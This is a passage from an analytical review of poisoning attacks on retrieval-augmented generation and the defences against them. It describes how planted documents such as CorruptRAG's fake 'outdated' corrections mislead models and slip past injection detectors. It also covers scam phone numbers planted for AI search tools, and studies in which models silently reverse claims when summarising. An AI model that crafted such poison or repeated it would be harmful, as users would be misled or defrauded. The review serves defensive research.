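Planting five documents per question takes a lot of effort and may attract attention. It also gives the attacker an easy majority. When Zhang and colleagues examined 50 items from Natural Questions, most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five. They therefore limited the attacker to one document, which accurate passages can outnumber.

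The CorruptRAG attack discredits the accurate passages in advance. The planted document mentions the true answer, describes it as outdated, and presents the false one as current. A page like this about Brackwater Pumps would note that older sources give 1984 and present 1991 as a recent correction. If the model also retrieves three pages that give 1984, they now look like the outdated sources the planted page describes. The attacker has to know the true answer, but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

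Models have good reason to defer to retrieved documents when their memory is out of date, and the attack exploits this with a planted page that looks like the correction retrieval should supply. Zhang and colleagues say that models tend to trust recent information, though they did not test that explanation separately. The attack did not depend on any single word, since it still worked when they removed terms such as "latest" or "outdated" one at a time.

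In one version, the document follows a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose, which is meant to influence answers to related questions as well. Across three question sets and four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, the two versions succeeded on 84% to 98% of target questions.

CorruptRAG resembles prompt injection because it influences how the model treats other documents, but it uses a claim instead of a command. Defences against commands had little effect on it. A detector based on a language model caught 95% of prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG's documents, a lower rate than the 20% of clean texts it wrongly flagged. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 78% to 63%, while the rate for CorruptRAG's template stayed at 94%.

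*ToxicRAG*, from 2026, expands the false correction into a story. The planted document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. A language model checks that the story produces the false answer and revises it if necessary, though the attack achieved most of its effect without revision. Across four small models, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of target questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO.

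The documents did not need to rank highly. On Natural Questions, a planted passage ranked first for 47% of questions, compared with 90% when the same researchers planted PoisonedRAG's documents. Yet with Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 32% for PoisonedRAG's documents. Like the single-document results in the table above, this shows that once a document reaches the context, its content matters more than its match with the question.

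The exact rates are less reliable. For Natural Questions, the researchers added 100 planted passages, one per question, to a collection of only 115 to 127 clean ones. Planted documents, most of them written for other questions, filled 47% of the retrieved places, which left few accurate passages to contradict the attacker. Each figure also comes from a single run, and two runs with the same model, retriever and settings gave 88% and 71%. That 17-point gap is wider than the attack's lead of 5 to 9 points over its nearest rival on that question set. The experiments show that an invented correction can mislead small models, but not that this attack is better than the alternatives.

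CorruptRAG's template also did much worse in the same tests, succeeding on 47% to 58% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 89% to 97% in its inventors' tests. The cause is unclear because the two teams used different models, retrievers and scoring methods.

### Tests across many attacks and defences

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the same tests on 13 attacks. Seven are designed to make the system give a chosen false answer, and the others to make it refuse. Some of the team also developed CorruptRAG, so they were partly evaluating their own work.

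When Zhang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, it succeeded on 62% of target questions from Natural Questions, well below the 97% originally reported. They attribute the gap mainly to using a different model, because the original one, Google's PaLM 2, is no longer available. They also used a model to judge answers instead of substring matching, which may explain some of the gap.

They then added passages containing the correct answer to the collection, in a medium and a large amount. Judging by the retrieval scores, the attacker planted five documents per question in all these tests, including those of CorruptRAG. Each cell gives the share of retrieved places that planted documents filled, followed by the ASR:

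| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 96%, ASR 62% | 48%, ASR 11% | 19%, ASR 3% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 86%, ASR 89% | 7%, ASR 14% | 0%, ASR 0% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded | 95%, ASR 88% | 40%, ASR 50% | 17%, ASR 20% |

Accurate passages weakened the attacks in two ways. They took places in the results that planted documents would have filled, which was the only effect on CorruptRAG's template, because it disappeared from the results. They also contradicted the planted documents that remained. PoisonedRAG still filled almost half the places after the medium expansion but succeeded on only 11% of questions. The reworded CorruptRAG, with slightly fewer places, succeeded on 50%, presumably because it gives the model a reason to discount the passages that contradict it.

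Retrieving more passages did not have this effect. On the original collection, most attacks worked about as well with 30 retrieved passages as with five, because most questions had only one passage with the right answer and the extra passages were largely irrelevant. Protection depends on how many good sources cover the question. An attacker who plants a false founding year for a small pump manufacturer may face only one or two correct pages, compared with hundreds for a famous scientist's birthplace.

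The defences varied widely in effectiveness. Against PoisonedRAG on the original collection, rewording the question left the ASR at 62%, and a filter for unnatural text reduced it only to 60%. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which change how the model works through its passages, reduced it to 57% and 58%. RobustRAG, which reads the passages separately and then combines the answers, reduced it to 31%. TrustRAG, which filters the passages and also changes how the model uses them, did best. It reduced the ASR to 5% and raised accuracy to 68%, from 27% without a defence. On this question set, it kept the ASR at 6% or less for all seven attacks that aim for a chosen answer. Zhang and colleagues still call its protection partial, based on their wider tests.

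The choice of model made less difference. Across ten models from early 2025 or before, PoisonedRAG's success rate ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 76% for Google's Gemini. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted planted commands best, with the simpler prompt injection succeeding 65% of the time, compared with 83% or more for every other model. This resistance carried over only partly to false claims, as PoisonedRAG succeeded on 56% of questions with Claude and the reworded CorruptRAG on 79%. These models are now well over a year old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

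The system around the model can also weaken attacks. Attacks worked less well in conversations, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier turns and may therefore retrieve different passages, and against systems such as FLARE that skip retrieval when they do not need it. Skipping retrieval is the only kind of reliance control that changes *r* as well as *s*, because a document the system never fetches cannot affect the answer.

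### Planted pages in deployed AI search

The clearest cases outside the laboratory involve false customer-service numbers. In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers published a study of automated campaigns to plant these numbers. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), scammers post false numbers for airlines, travel sites and banks where AI search tools will find them, including on government and university websites. A customer who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may get one of these numbers and reach a call centre that charges far more than the airline. Archived copies of the posts can still supply the number after the originals are deleted.

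The security companies Aurascape and ZeroFox have described the same method. Aurascape reported planted airline phone numbers in December 2025, and Gizmodo named Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews as systems that could repeat such numbers. ZeroFox found that the scammers write their pages as questions and put matching content on many sites, including the book site Goodreads. Writing pages as questions helps meet the retrieval condition, much as in PoisonedRAG, and matching pages can take up several of the retrieved results. The scammers appear to have found similar techniques by trial and error, or by borrowing from search-engine marketing.

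A phone number is also a good falsehood to plant. A model has probably memorized few support numbers reliably, so the planted page may not contradict anything it has memorized. Even a model that treated the page as unreliable would often have no other number to give, and could at best send the customer to the company's website.

These reports show that the campaigns exist and that chatbots have repeated some of the numbers, but not how often this happens. The Israeli researchers' own detection system found attacks on 374 brands, but some of those attacks may have failed, and Globes gives no success rate or number of victims. All these researchers work in security, where alarming findings attract customers.

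Google classed the report as outside the scope of its vulnerability reward programme. OpenAI closed it as not reproducible, saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. That is a fair objection to a single screenshot, but a scam that works on one query in twenty can still be profitable. Repeating the queries would show how often the scam appears in the answers.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. These figures measure how often the chatbots showed risky sites, not how often poisoning succeeded,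 because a fake shop can appear in the results even if nobody aimed it at a chatbot.

Lawfare describes a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about deliberate political falsehoods spread by the Pravda network. The network consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods as fact a third of the time. They often cited the network's articles, which suggests that retrieval was responsible in those cases, although some of the falsehoods could also have been in the models' training data.

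Other demonstrations consist of a single success. Landymore recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion. AdNews described a false report of Donald Trump's death in DuckDuckGo's AI summary. Neither account includes the number of failed attempts. The experiment with an invented concept that Southern reported is more useful in this respect because it included failures as well as a success.

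Almost nobody else had written about the journalist's hot-dog record or the invented concept. In Podqi's test, too, risky shops most often displaced the smaller brands. These results fit the benchmark's finding that attacks weaken as the number of accurate passages grows, though none of the three tests was designed to measure this. The death report is a partial exception because there are many accurate pages about Trump, but a claim of sudden news can make all of them look out of date.

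## Does more deference mean more successful attacks?

When a model's only context is a false passage, giving that passage more weight makes the false answer more likely. It is less certain whether the same holds for a whole RAG system under attack. No published study appears to have poisoned the same system before and after training its model to be faithful to its context.

The best evidence comes from experiments that change one model's deference without changing its knowledge. Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because the models also differ in what they know and how well they read. Many other studies only measure how often models repeat a falsehood they are shown.

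### One model at different settings

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, changed deference without any retraining. At each step of an answer, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Jiang and colleagues calculated these probabilities with and without the passage, then blended the two:

$$q_\tau(y) \propto p_{\text{mem}}(y)^{1-\tau}\, p_{\text{ctx}}(y)^{\tau}$$

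Here *p*<sub>mem</sub>(*y*) is the probability of token *y* from memory alone, *p*<sub>ctx</sub>(*y*) is its probability with the passage, and τ controls the passage's influence. At τ = 0 the passage has no effect, at τ = 1 it has its normal effect, and values above 1 exaggerate its effect.

Suppose a model answering from memory favours 1984 over 1991 by 9 to 1 as the founding year of Brackwater Pumps, but favours 1991 by 81 to 1 after reading a poisoned page. If each year is one token, the blend still favours 1984 by about 2.4 to 1 at τ = 0.2. The two years are equally likely at τ = 1/3, and the blend favours 1991 by 3 to 1 at τ = 0.5.

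For each model, Jiang and colleagues picked facts that it got right from memory in three different wordings. They then supplied a passage with a wrong answer of the same type, such as Lyon for the capital of France. In a second test they picked facts the model got wrong and supplied an accurate passage. Each test had 400 questions, and these are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | False passage, τ = 0 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 1 | Accurate passage, τ = 0 | τ = 0.75 | τ = 1 |
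|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 92 | 18 | 4.5 | 2 | 71 | 59.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 16 | 5.3 | 0 | 66 | 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 73 | 89.5 |

Only the weight on the passage changed, so it must have caused the differences. The models still scored 81% to 87% at τ = 0.75 when memory and passage were both right, so garbled output doesn't explain the drop between τ = 0 and τ = 0.75. Garbling becomes a problem well above τ = 1. At τ = 2, Llama3-8B scored 21% on those same questions, partly because it had begun copying long stretches of the passage.

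In normal use (τ = 1), these models already deferred almost completely, keeping the right answer on about 5% of questions or fewer. Making them more deferential would therefore barely help an attacker in this test, though a defender could gain a lot by making them less deferential. The test used only simple substitutions, with no persuasive writing and no accurate passage to contradict them.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, come closer to testing a model adjusted for faithfulness. They got four small models to follow passages that contradicted their memory by using steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. The models still answered well from memory when they had no passage, but they became substantially more susceptible to irrelevant or misleading passages. Those passages were distractions and were not written to plant a particular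 answer, so the result doesn't give an attack success rate.

Goyal and Daumé's other experiment shows how ordinary checks can miss this kind of damage. They steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and the models mostly kept refusing plainly harmful ones. But jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked more often on all four models.

### Before and after instruction tuning

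Training experiments also compare versions of the same model, though training can change more than how much the model defers to its context. Lee and colleagues compared two kinds of instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to respond to requests.

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, studied the effect of that stage as a whole. They gave four models and their untuned base versions 1,464 multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. The score is the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the paragraph but got wrong with it, by choosing the option it argued for. The researchers put the paragraph in three places: in the same message as the question, in a separate message from the user, or in an earlier message from the assistant. These are the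 scores before and after tuning on the Natural Questions items:

| Model | Same message | Separate user message | Assistant's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 46.9% → 67.1% | 52.3% → 77.3% | 66.4% → 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% → 88.2% | 52.7% → 92.4% | 65.9% → 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3% → 79.2% | 68.6% → 84.6% | 78.7% → 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% → 54.6% | 54.6% → 84.3% | 62.4% → 82.9% |

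Across all three question sets, the tuned version accepted more misinformation in 31 of 36 comparisons. Four of the five exceptions occurred when the misinformation was in the assistant's message. After tuning, three of the four models were most susceptible when it was in a separate message from the user, so where a RAG system puts its retrieved pages may affect how readily the model accepts their content.

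Part of the rise may come from the models following instructions better, because the prompt told them to choose the correct answer "based on the document". The two versions of a model could also answer different questions from memory, so their scores cover different sets of questions. Tuning may not always have this effect. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* cites earlier work in which training a model on facts it had already learned made it rely more on memory, while training on counterfactual examples made it rely more on context.

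### Stronger models and the errors of resistance

Comparisons between models suggest that stronger ones resist attacks slightly better. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that attacks may work less well on GPT-4o than on weaker models. GPT-4o also followed far fewer of ConFiQA's false contexts than the small open models did. In the ten-model benchmark, PoisonedRAG succeeded least often on GPT-4o, but still more than half the time.

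GPT-4o's lower deference may not be what protected it, because the model also has more factual knowledge. A model can detect that a page contradicts a fact only if it has learned that fact. In Han and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 93.5% of the Natural Questions items without a document, compared with 60% to 64% for the four tuned open models.

Resisting the context also causes errors. In Jiang and colleagues' second test, models that ignored an accurate passage corrected almost none of their mistakes. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a less obvious kind of error in summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in the central claim, which agreed with what models typically believe in one document and contradicted it in the other. They then measured how much less often models reported the contradicting claim than the agreeing one,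 counting only claims reported as written or with a clearly separate disclaimer.

When the prompt only asked for a summary, every model was less faithful to claims it disbelieved, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 26.1 for the 70B version and 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The larger Llama's gap widened to 40.7 points when it was asked to reason step by step before summarising. Some models changed claims without saying so. On documents about safety and social bias, one 70B model reversed the source's claim without notice 46.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet declined to summarise 46.6% of such documents, which at least lets the user see that something is wrong.

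That 70B model reversed only 6.2% of those claims before training with DPO, the method Context-DPO uses to increase deference. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the training data marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. The same method can therefore make a model more or less deferential, depending on which answers the trainers prefer.

A model with this habit might resist some poisoned pages, but it would be a poor choice for someone checking what a page claims. The gaps nearly disappeared on subjective topics, where models had no firm belief. The same is probably true for facts like a small firm's founding year or support phone number, so the habit would give little protection against poisoned pages about them.

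### How often false context wins

The remaining studies measure how much damage false context does and what limits it, but they don't vary deference. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) built a medical test called MedCounterFact from 203 questions about treatments, each with reports of the relevant clinical trials. They created 809 altered items by replacing the real treatment throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They left the trial results unchanged, so a report might now credit heroin or a bowling ball with a real drug's benefits.

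When given the trial reports, nine models reached much the same conclusions about the substitutes as about the real treatments. Without the reports, they answered "uncertain" more often for the substitutes. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, replacing the real treatment with a substitute raised no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by more than 13 percentage points. Size made little difference, as Llama-3.1-405B did about as badly as the 8B version. In up to 80% of the written reasoning about toxic substances, the models showed no awareness that anything was wrong.

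Accepting the nonsense words is reasonable, since new drugs have unfamiliar names, but the models responded to mustard gas in much the same way. To look for a possible reason, Mo and colleagues used a small classifier that could distinguish Qwen2.5-7B's internal representations of treatments from those of everyday objects. After about six mentions of "toaster" in the altered trials, the classifier consistently labelled the word a treatment. Random medical sentences containing the word did not have this effect. This result covers only one word in one model, but it suggests that repetition can displace what a model learned in training.

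Every report in a MedCounterFact context supports the falsehood, which makes it easy for the falsehood to succeed. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, also tested mixed evidence on health questions. They used web pages that experts had labelled helpful or harmful, and had a language model write misleading versions of the helpful ones. The misleading pages made models agree with the medical evidence substantially less often, but the models resisted them when a helpful page was also present.

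Models also resisted misinformation about COVID better than other health misinformation. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain this. The models' training data also contains a great deal about COVID, so strong prior knowledge could produce the same result.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how often retrieved passages made models abandon answers they had got right without them. With three false passages, GPT-4o lost 56.8% of its correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B lost 56.3%. With three ordinary Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o still lost 37.8% and Llama 41.7%. At first sight, the false content accounts for only about 19 percentage points of GPT-4o's loss and 15 of Llama's.

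The effect looks larger in the wording of the wrong answers. Yigit-Sert scored each one from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and the average was about 1.6 points higher with false passages than with ordinary ones. Because the scale stops at 2, the errors with ordinary passages averaged at most about 0.4, so most were hedged. The false passages produced confident errors, which are more likely to mislead a reader.

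Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, altered passages after the retriever had picked them, as an intruder with access to a system's cache might. Simple rules swapped names, changed numbers or inserted negations. The system gave three passages to a compressed Llama 3.1 8B and told it to answer only from them, or to reply that it did not have enough information. The questions covered 37 well-known facts:

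| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers containing the planted value | Answers declining to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

An attack success rate would be closer to the third column than the second. With all three passages altered, the model lost most of its correct answers, but it usually declined to commit to an answer and seldom repeated the planted value. The rows also cover different questions, because the rules could alter only passages that contained something they could change. An earlier version of the study had no true baseline because a bug put an altered passage into every supposedly clean test. Fasolino has since withdrawn the ranking of the three kinds of alteration.

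The instruction to use only the context stopped the model from using facts it knew. With no documents and permission to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. With three accurate but irrelevant passages and the instruction to use only the context, it declined to answer all 147 times. Fasolino did not test altered passages with an instruction that let the model use its own knowledge, which would have shown how much of the damage came from restricting it to the context.

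### Obedience or gullibility

A high score on a test such as the counterfactual part of FaithEval can mean two things. The model may be doing as the prompt asks and reporting the passage, whatever its memory holds. Or it may give the passage's answer even to someone who wants to know what is true. Different questions about the same poisoned Brackwater page would separate the two:

| Model | "What founding year does this page give?" | "When was the firm actually founded?" |
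|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 1991 | 1984 |
| Gullible | 1991 | 1991 |
| Stubborn | 1984 | 1984 |

FaithEval prompts models only for the context's answer, as the first question here does. It can therefore identify a model that sticks to its own answer, but it gives the same score to a model that merely follows the instruction and one that accepts the context as true. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests for language models, includes FaithEval and counts following a false premise as a success. Giri and colleagues point out a similar gap in tools that grade RAG systems, which give a good faithfulness score to an answer drawn from a poisoned document.

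Han and colleagues tested something close to the second question by adding an instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge if the document seemed wrong. On Natural Questions, this cut GPT-4o's acceptance of misinformation by about 69% and GPT-4o mini's by about 20%, but it had little effect on the four open models. Much of GPT-4o's deference was therefore a response to its instructions. The open models may have failed to recognize the misinformation, or they may have ignored the new instruction.

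The distinction matters to the developer, who can fix an obedient model by changing the prompt but would have to retrain a gullible one or check its documents some other way. It does not help a reader whose search engine tells its model to answer only from the retrieved pages, because both kinds of model will answer 1991.

### The missing before-and-after test

Zhang, Peng and colleagues' training, which made Llama-3.1-8B more willing to follow false contexts, is among the nearest substitutes for a poisoning test. But the model read one supplied context at a time, with no retriever and no competing passages. A direct test could work like this:

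1. Take one open model and train several copies for context-faithfulness, each more strongly than the last. Train another copy for just as long on data unrelated to conflicts, to show what training does by itself.
2. Check that all the copies answer equally well without documents. Sort the questions by whether the original model knew the answer.
3. Connect every copy to the same retriever and collection, then plant one document per question. Use one set of planted documents for all the copies and another that the attacker has revised against each copy.
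4. Vary the number of accurate passages beside the planted one from none to four.
5. Run every question with an instruction to use only the context and again with one that allows memory. Count correct answers, refusals and hedged answers as well as the attacker's answers.

With 100 questions per copy and success rates near 50%, a difference of up to about 14 points between the copies could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, that margin falls to about 4 points. Comparing the copies question by question would narrow it further.

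Faithfulness training could make attacks more or less successful, depending on which other pages are retrieved. If the planted page is the only relevant one, the training should raise the success rate, mostly on facts the model knows. Some attacks' success rates can't rise much, since GPT-4o-mini already accepted 99% of the CorruptRAG template documents it received. But if four accurate pages give 1984, a model that relies more on its documents also relies more on those four, so the training could make it safer. CorruptRAG might undo that benefit, because its documents describe the accurate pages as out of date.

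## Telling or training a model to doubt its documents

The simplest way to control how much a model relies on its documents is to add an instruction to the prompt. A developer can do this without retraining the model or changing the retriever, and can word the instruction differently for a summariser and a search engine. It only works if the model follows the instruction and has enough knowledge to assess a page.

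### Three instructions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, tested three such instructions:

- **Context only:** answer from the documents, even if they are wrong, and say "I don't know" if none is relevant.
- **Context first:** follow any relevant document, right or wrong, and use memory only if there is none.
- **Memory first:** give the remembered answer if sure of it, and otherwise use the documents.

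Suppose a model is sure that the founding year of Brackwater Pumps is 1984. If it obeyed perfectly, it would answer like this:

| Instruction | Page gives 1984 | Page gives 1991 | Page is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context only | 1984 | 1991 | "I don't know" |
| Context first | 1984 | 1991 | 1984 |
| Memory first | 1984 | 1984 | 1984 |

Only "memory first" works against a poisoned page that gives the year as 1991, and only because the model has high confidence in the true year. Otherwise, it would rely on the page.

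Wu and colleagues scored whether models followed the instruction, so 1991 counted as correct wherever the instruction called for it. They tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models on three sets of questions, with at most one relevant document among the irrelevant ones. No model handled more than half of the questions correctly under all three instructions and with all three kinds of page. This test is strict because a model must handle each question correctly nine times. A model that followed the instruction 92% of the time in each condition would pass on only 47% of questions if its errors were independent.

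More worryingly, the same instruction had opposite effects on different models. When the page contradicted what a model had memorized, the Qwen models did up to almost 20 points better under "context only" than under the other two instructions, while the Llama models did up to 10 points worse. A developer can't assume that an instruction tested on one model will work on another.

The "context only" instruction also lowered accuracy when the page was right, by up to 12.1 points for the smaller Qwen model and 4.1 for the smaller Llama. In samples of questions that models got wrong only under this instruction, 52% to 98% of the errors were refusals, even though the documents contained the answer.

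Even when models were allowed to answer from memory, they didn't always do so. When the only document was irrelevant, they often answered "no", "none" or "0". One model given such a document answered "No" when asked whether plants make food by photosynthesis or "moonthesis".

### Prompts that urge skepticism

None of these instructions warns the model that a page may be false. In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a skeptical prompt that does, telling the model it could reject an incorrect or misleading context and use its own judgement. They compared it with a neutral prompt and a "faithful" one, which told the model to trust the context over its own judgement.

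Each model read one false passage, written by PoisonedRAG's method. The table gives F1 scores on Natural Questions, which equal the percentage of correct answers when a model never says "I don't know":

| Model | No documents | Faithful prompt | Neutral prompt | Skeptical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 33 | 49 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 5 | 35 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 26 | 60 | 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81 | 30 | 37 | 44 |
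| Llama 3 70B | 91 | 21 | 51 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93 | 18 | 59 | 87 |

GPT-4's score rose from 5 to 79 on the same questions with the same false passages. The faithful prompt had little benefit to justify its risk, since it raised GPT-4's score only from 98 to 99 when the passage was accurate.

The skeptical prompt helped the stronger models most and made GPT-3.5 worse. On HotpotQA, it also slightly lowered Llama 3 8B's score and raised Llama 3 70B's by less than three points. Su and colleagues attributed the difference to knowledge and reasoning ability. Knowledge alone can't explain it, since GPT-3.5 answered as many questions without documents as Llama 3 70B did. GPT-3.5 may have performed worse because the prompt was more complicated. Han and colleagues found a similar split between GPT-4o and four open models.

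Even with the skeptical prompt, every model did worse than with no documents.

The test also makes skepticism look easier than it is. Each question offered the true answer, the attacker's answer and "I don't know". A model that rejects a page's answer of 1991 can pick 1984 by elimination, even if its training included nothing about Brackwater Pumps. A real user doesn't supply the right answer as an option. Besides warning the model, the skeptical prompt added two choices, each stating that the context was wrong and giving one of the two answers.

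Some of the skeptical prompt's benefit was unrelated to poisoning. When Su and colleagues supplied the closest genuine passage from the collection, which often lacked the answer, the skeptical prompt raised GPT-4's score from 73 to 93. The neutral prompt had told models to say "I don't know" if they couldn't find the answer, while the skeptical prompt let them use what they had learned in training.

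With accurate passages, skepticism lowered no model's score on Natural Questions by more than about two points. But the models could already answer most of these questions without the passages, so an accurate passage rarely contradicted what they had learned in training. Skepticism should do the most harm when that learned information is out of date and the passage is right, and this test contains few such cases.

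In a fuller test, Su and colleagues planted five passages per question and had a retriever choose ten from the whole collection. The skeptical prompt raised GPT-4's score from 45 to 70 and Claude's from 76 to 85, but GPT-3.5's fell from 41 to 39. Switching to a retriever that returned planted passages less often raised GPT-4's score to 60 with the neutral prompt and 78 with the skeptical one, so a developer can gain from changing both the retriever and the prompt.

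All six models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones are also vulnerable. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) hid false claims among harmless text. Their attack succeeded 61.8% of the time on average against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small models, and larger ones may resist the attack better.

### Training a model to discount bad passages

If a model responds poorly to a warning, a developer can try to train the doubt in. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, first measured how much damage a little bad content does. They borrowed a formula from research on animal learning, the Rescorla–Wagner model, which in their simplified version is

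$$\Delta V = c\,(1 - V)$$

Here *V* is the share of a model's output that one type of content controls, Δ*V* is the increase when the model reads another piece of that type, and *c* is a constant fitted to the model. Suppose *c* is 0.3. The first bad piece does the most harm, raising *V* from 0 to 0.3. The second adds 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and the third adds about 0.15.

Measurements roughly fit this pattern. With 20 pieces of context, the first bad one cut Qwen2-1.5B's response quality from 74.1 to 61.9, and the next 18 together cut it to 47.8. One fake news item among accurate ones lowered GPT-4o's response quality by 23%.

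A cautionary sentence did little to help the small models in this study. It changed most of their fake news scores by a point or two, sometimes for the worse, but two of the four models improved noticeably on false facts.

The training method, RW-Steering, teaches the model to state which pieces of its context are inappropriate before it answers. Each training example contains a question, a mixture of good and bad pieces, and a single target text that identifies the inappropriate pieces and then gives a good answer. Wang and colleagues added examples with at most three bad pieces so that the model would also learn to ignore the few it failed to identify.

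They tested it on 20 pieces of context, raising the number of bad ones from 0 to 19. These are some of the scores for Qwen2-1.5B, beside those for a simpler method that deletes whatever the model flags as bad:

| Bad pieces out of 20 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.1 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 55.2 | 54.3 | 47.8 |
| Deleting flagged pieces | 74.9 | 72.7 | 58.4 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 55.5 |
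| RW-Steering | 77.6 | 76.4 | 75.8 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.2 |

After training, output quality hardly depended on the amount of bad content. Wang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 39.8% for their best model. Qwen2's average rose about 20 points, from 56 to 76. Ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well when every test had the same mixture of three good pieces and two bad ones, but did much worse when the mixture changed.

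RW-Steering does nearly the opposite of Context-DPO. Some of its bad content consists of facts with one element swapped, such as a statement that a French actress's mother tongue is English. Context-DPO rewards a model for repeating the swapped fact, while RW-Steering rewards it for giving the true answer, although RW-Steering also includes accurate pieces of context alongside the false one.

This result is promising for messy context but is only indirect evidence about poisoning. The bad content included hate speech and private data, which are easier to spot than a wrong year, and nobody had written any of it to fool the model being tested. The quality score averages two GPT-4o ratings, one for closeness to a reference answer and one for freedom from bad content, so it doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. The trained models all had fewer than 3 billion parameters. A CorruptRAG page,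 which describes the accurate pages as out of date, would be a much harder test.

In one of the failed alternatives, Wang and colleagues gave some models a separate stage of training in recognising bad content. The models got better at recognising it, but their answers didn't consistently improve, because they often kept using content they could identify as bad.

### Noticing a contradiction and repeating the lie

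In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) called this the "monitoring-control gap" and based a defence on it. Their poisoned documents came from Confundo, an attack that trains a model to write poison that still works after a system cleans, splits and rewords it. They tested two defensive prompts on DeepSeek-Chat, with 50 questions from Natural Questions and 50 from SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify.

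The first defence was a prompt that told the model to look for contradictions between documents, ignore suspicious claims and lean towards "I don't know" when the documents disagreed. The second used two calls to the model. One labelled the documents dangerous or safe, and the other answered from the documents if they were labelled safe and from memory if not.

| Defence | ASR, SciFact | ASR, Natural Questions | Mean ASR | "I don't know" |
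|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 14% | 34% | 0% |
| Look for contradictions | 40% | 8% | 24% | 82% |
| Two-stage danger check | 14% | 6% | 10% | 36% |

The contradiction prompt made the model refuse most poisoned questions, but 24 of 100 attacks still succeeded. The refusal and attack success rates add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have counted as both, presumably because the model declined to answer and then leaned towards the false claim. With samples this small, the fall from 34% to 24% could be chance, but the fall to 10% is too large for that.

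Unlike the prompt that pushed the model towards refusing, Su and colleagues' skeptical prompt pushed it towards its own judgement, cutting Claude's "I don't know" answers on false passages from 35% to 1%. "Be skeptical" can mean either, so a developer has to choose whether the model should refuse or rely on its own judgement.

Yu and colleagues report that, in its written reasoning, the model noticed the contradictions but still endorsed the poison. They don't count how often this happened in the 24 failures. The model may simply have judged badly, since a model that reads both 1984 and 1991 can notice the contradiction without knowing which year is wrong. In a related test, planted documents made up almost half of what the model retrieved, so it may have weighed the two sides and picked the wrong one. Wang and colleagues' result is better evidence that models fail to act on good judgement,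 because their models had labelled the content itself as bad.

### Keeping raw documents away from the writer

The remedy in Cordon-MAS is never to show a retrieved document to the model that writes the answer. It splits the work into four roles, all played by the same language model with different prompts:

1. An extractor reads the documents and copies each relevant claim onto a card with fixed fields, such as the entity, the relation, the object and the source. It doesn't judge whether the claim is true.
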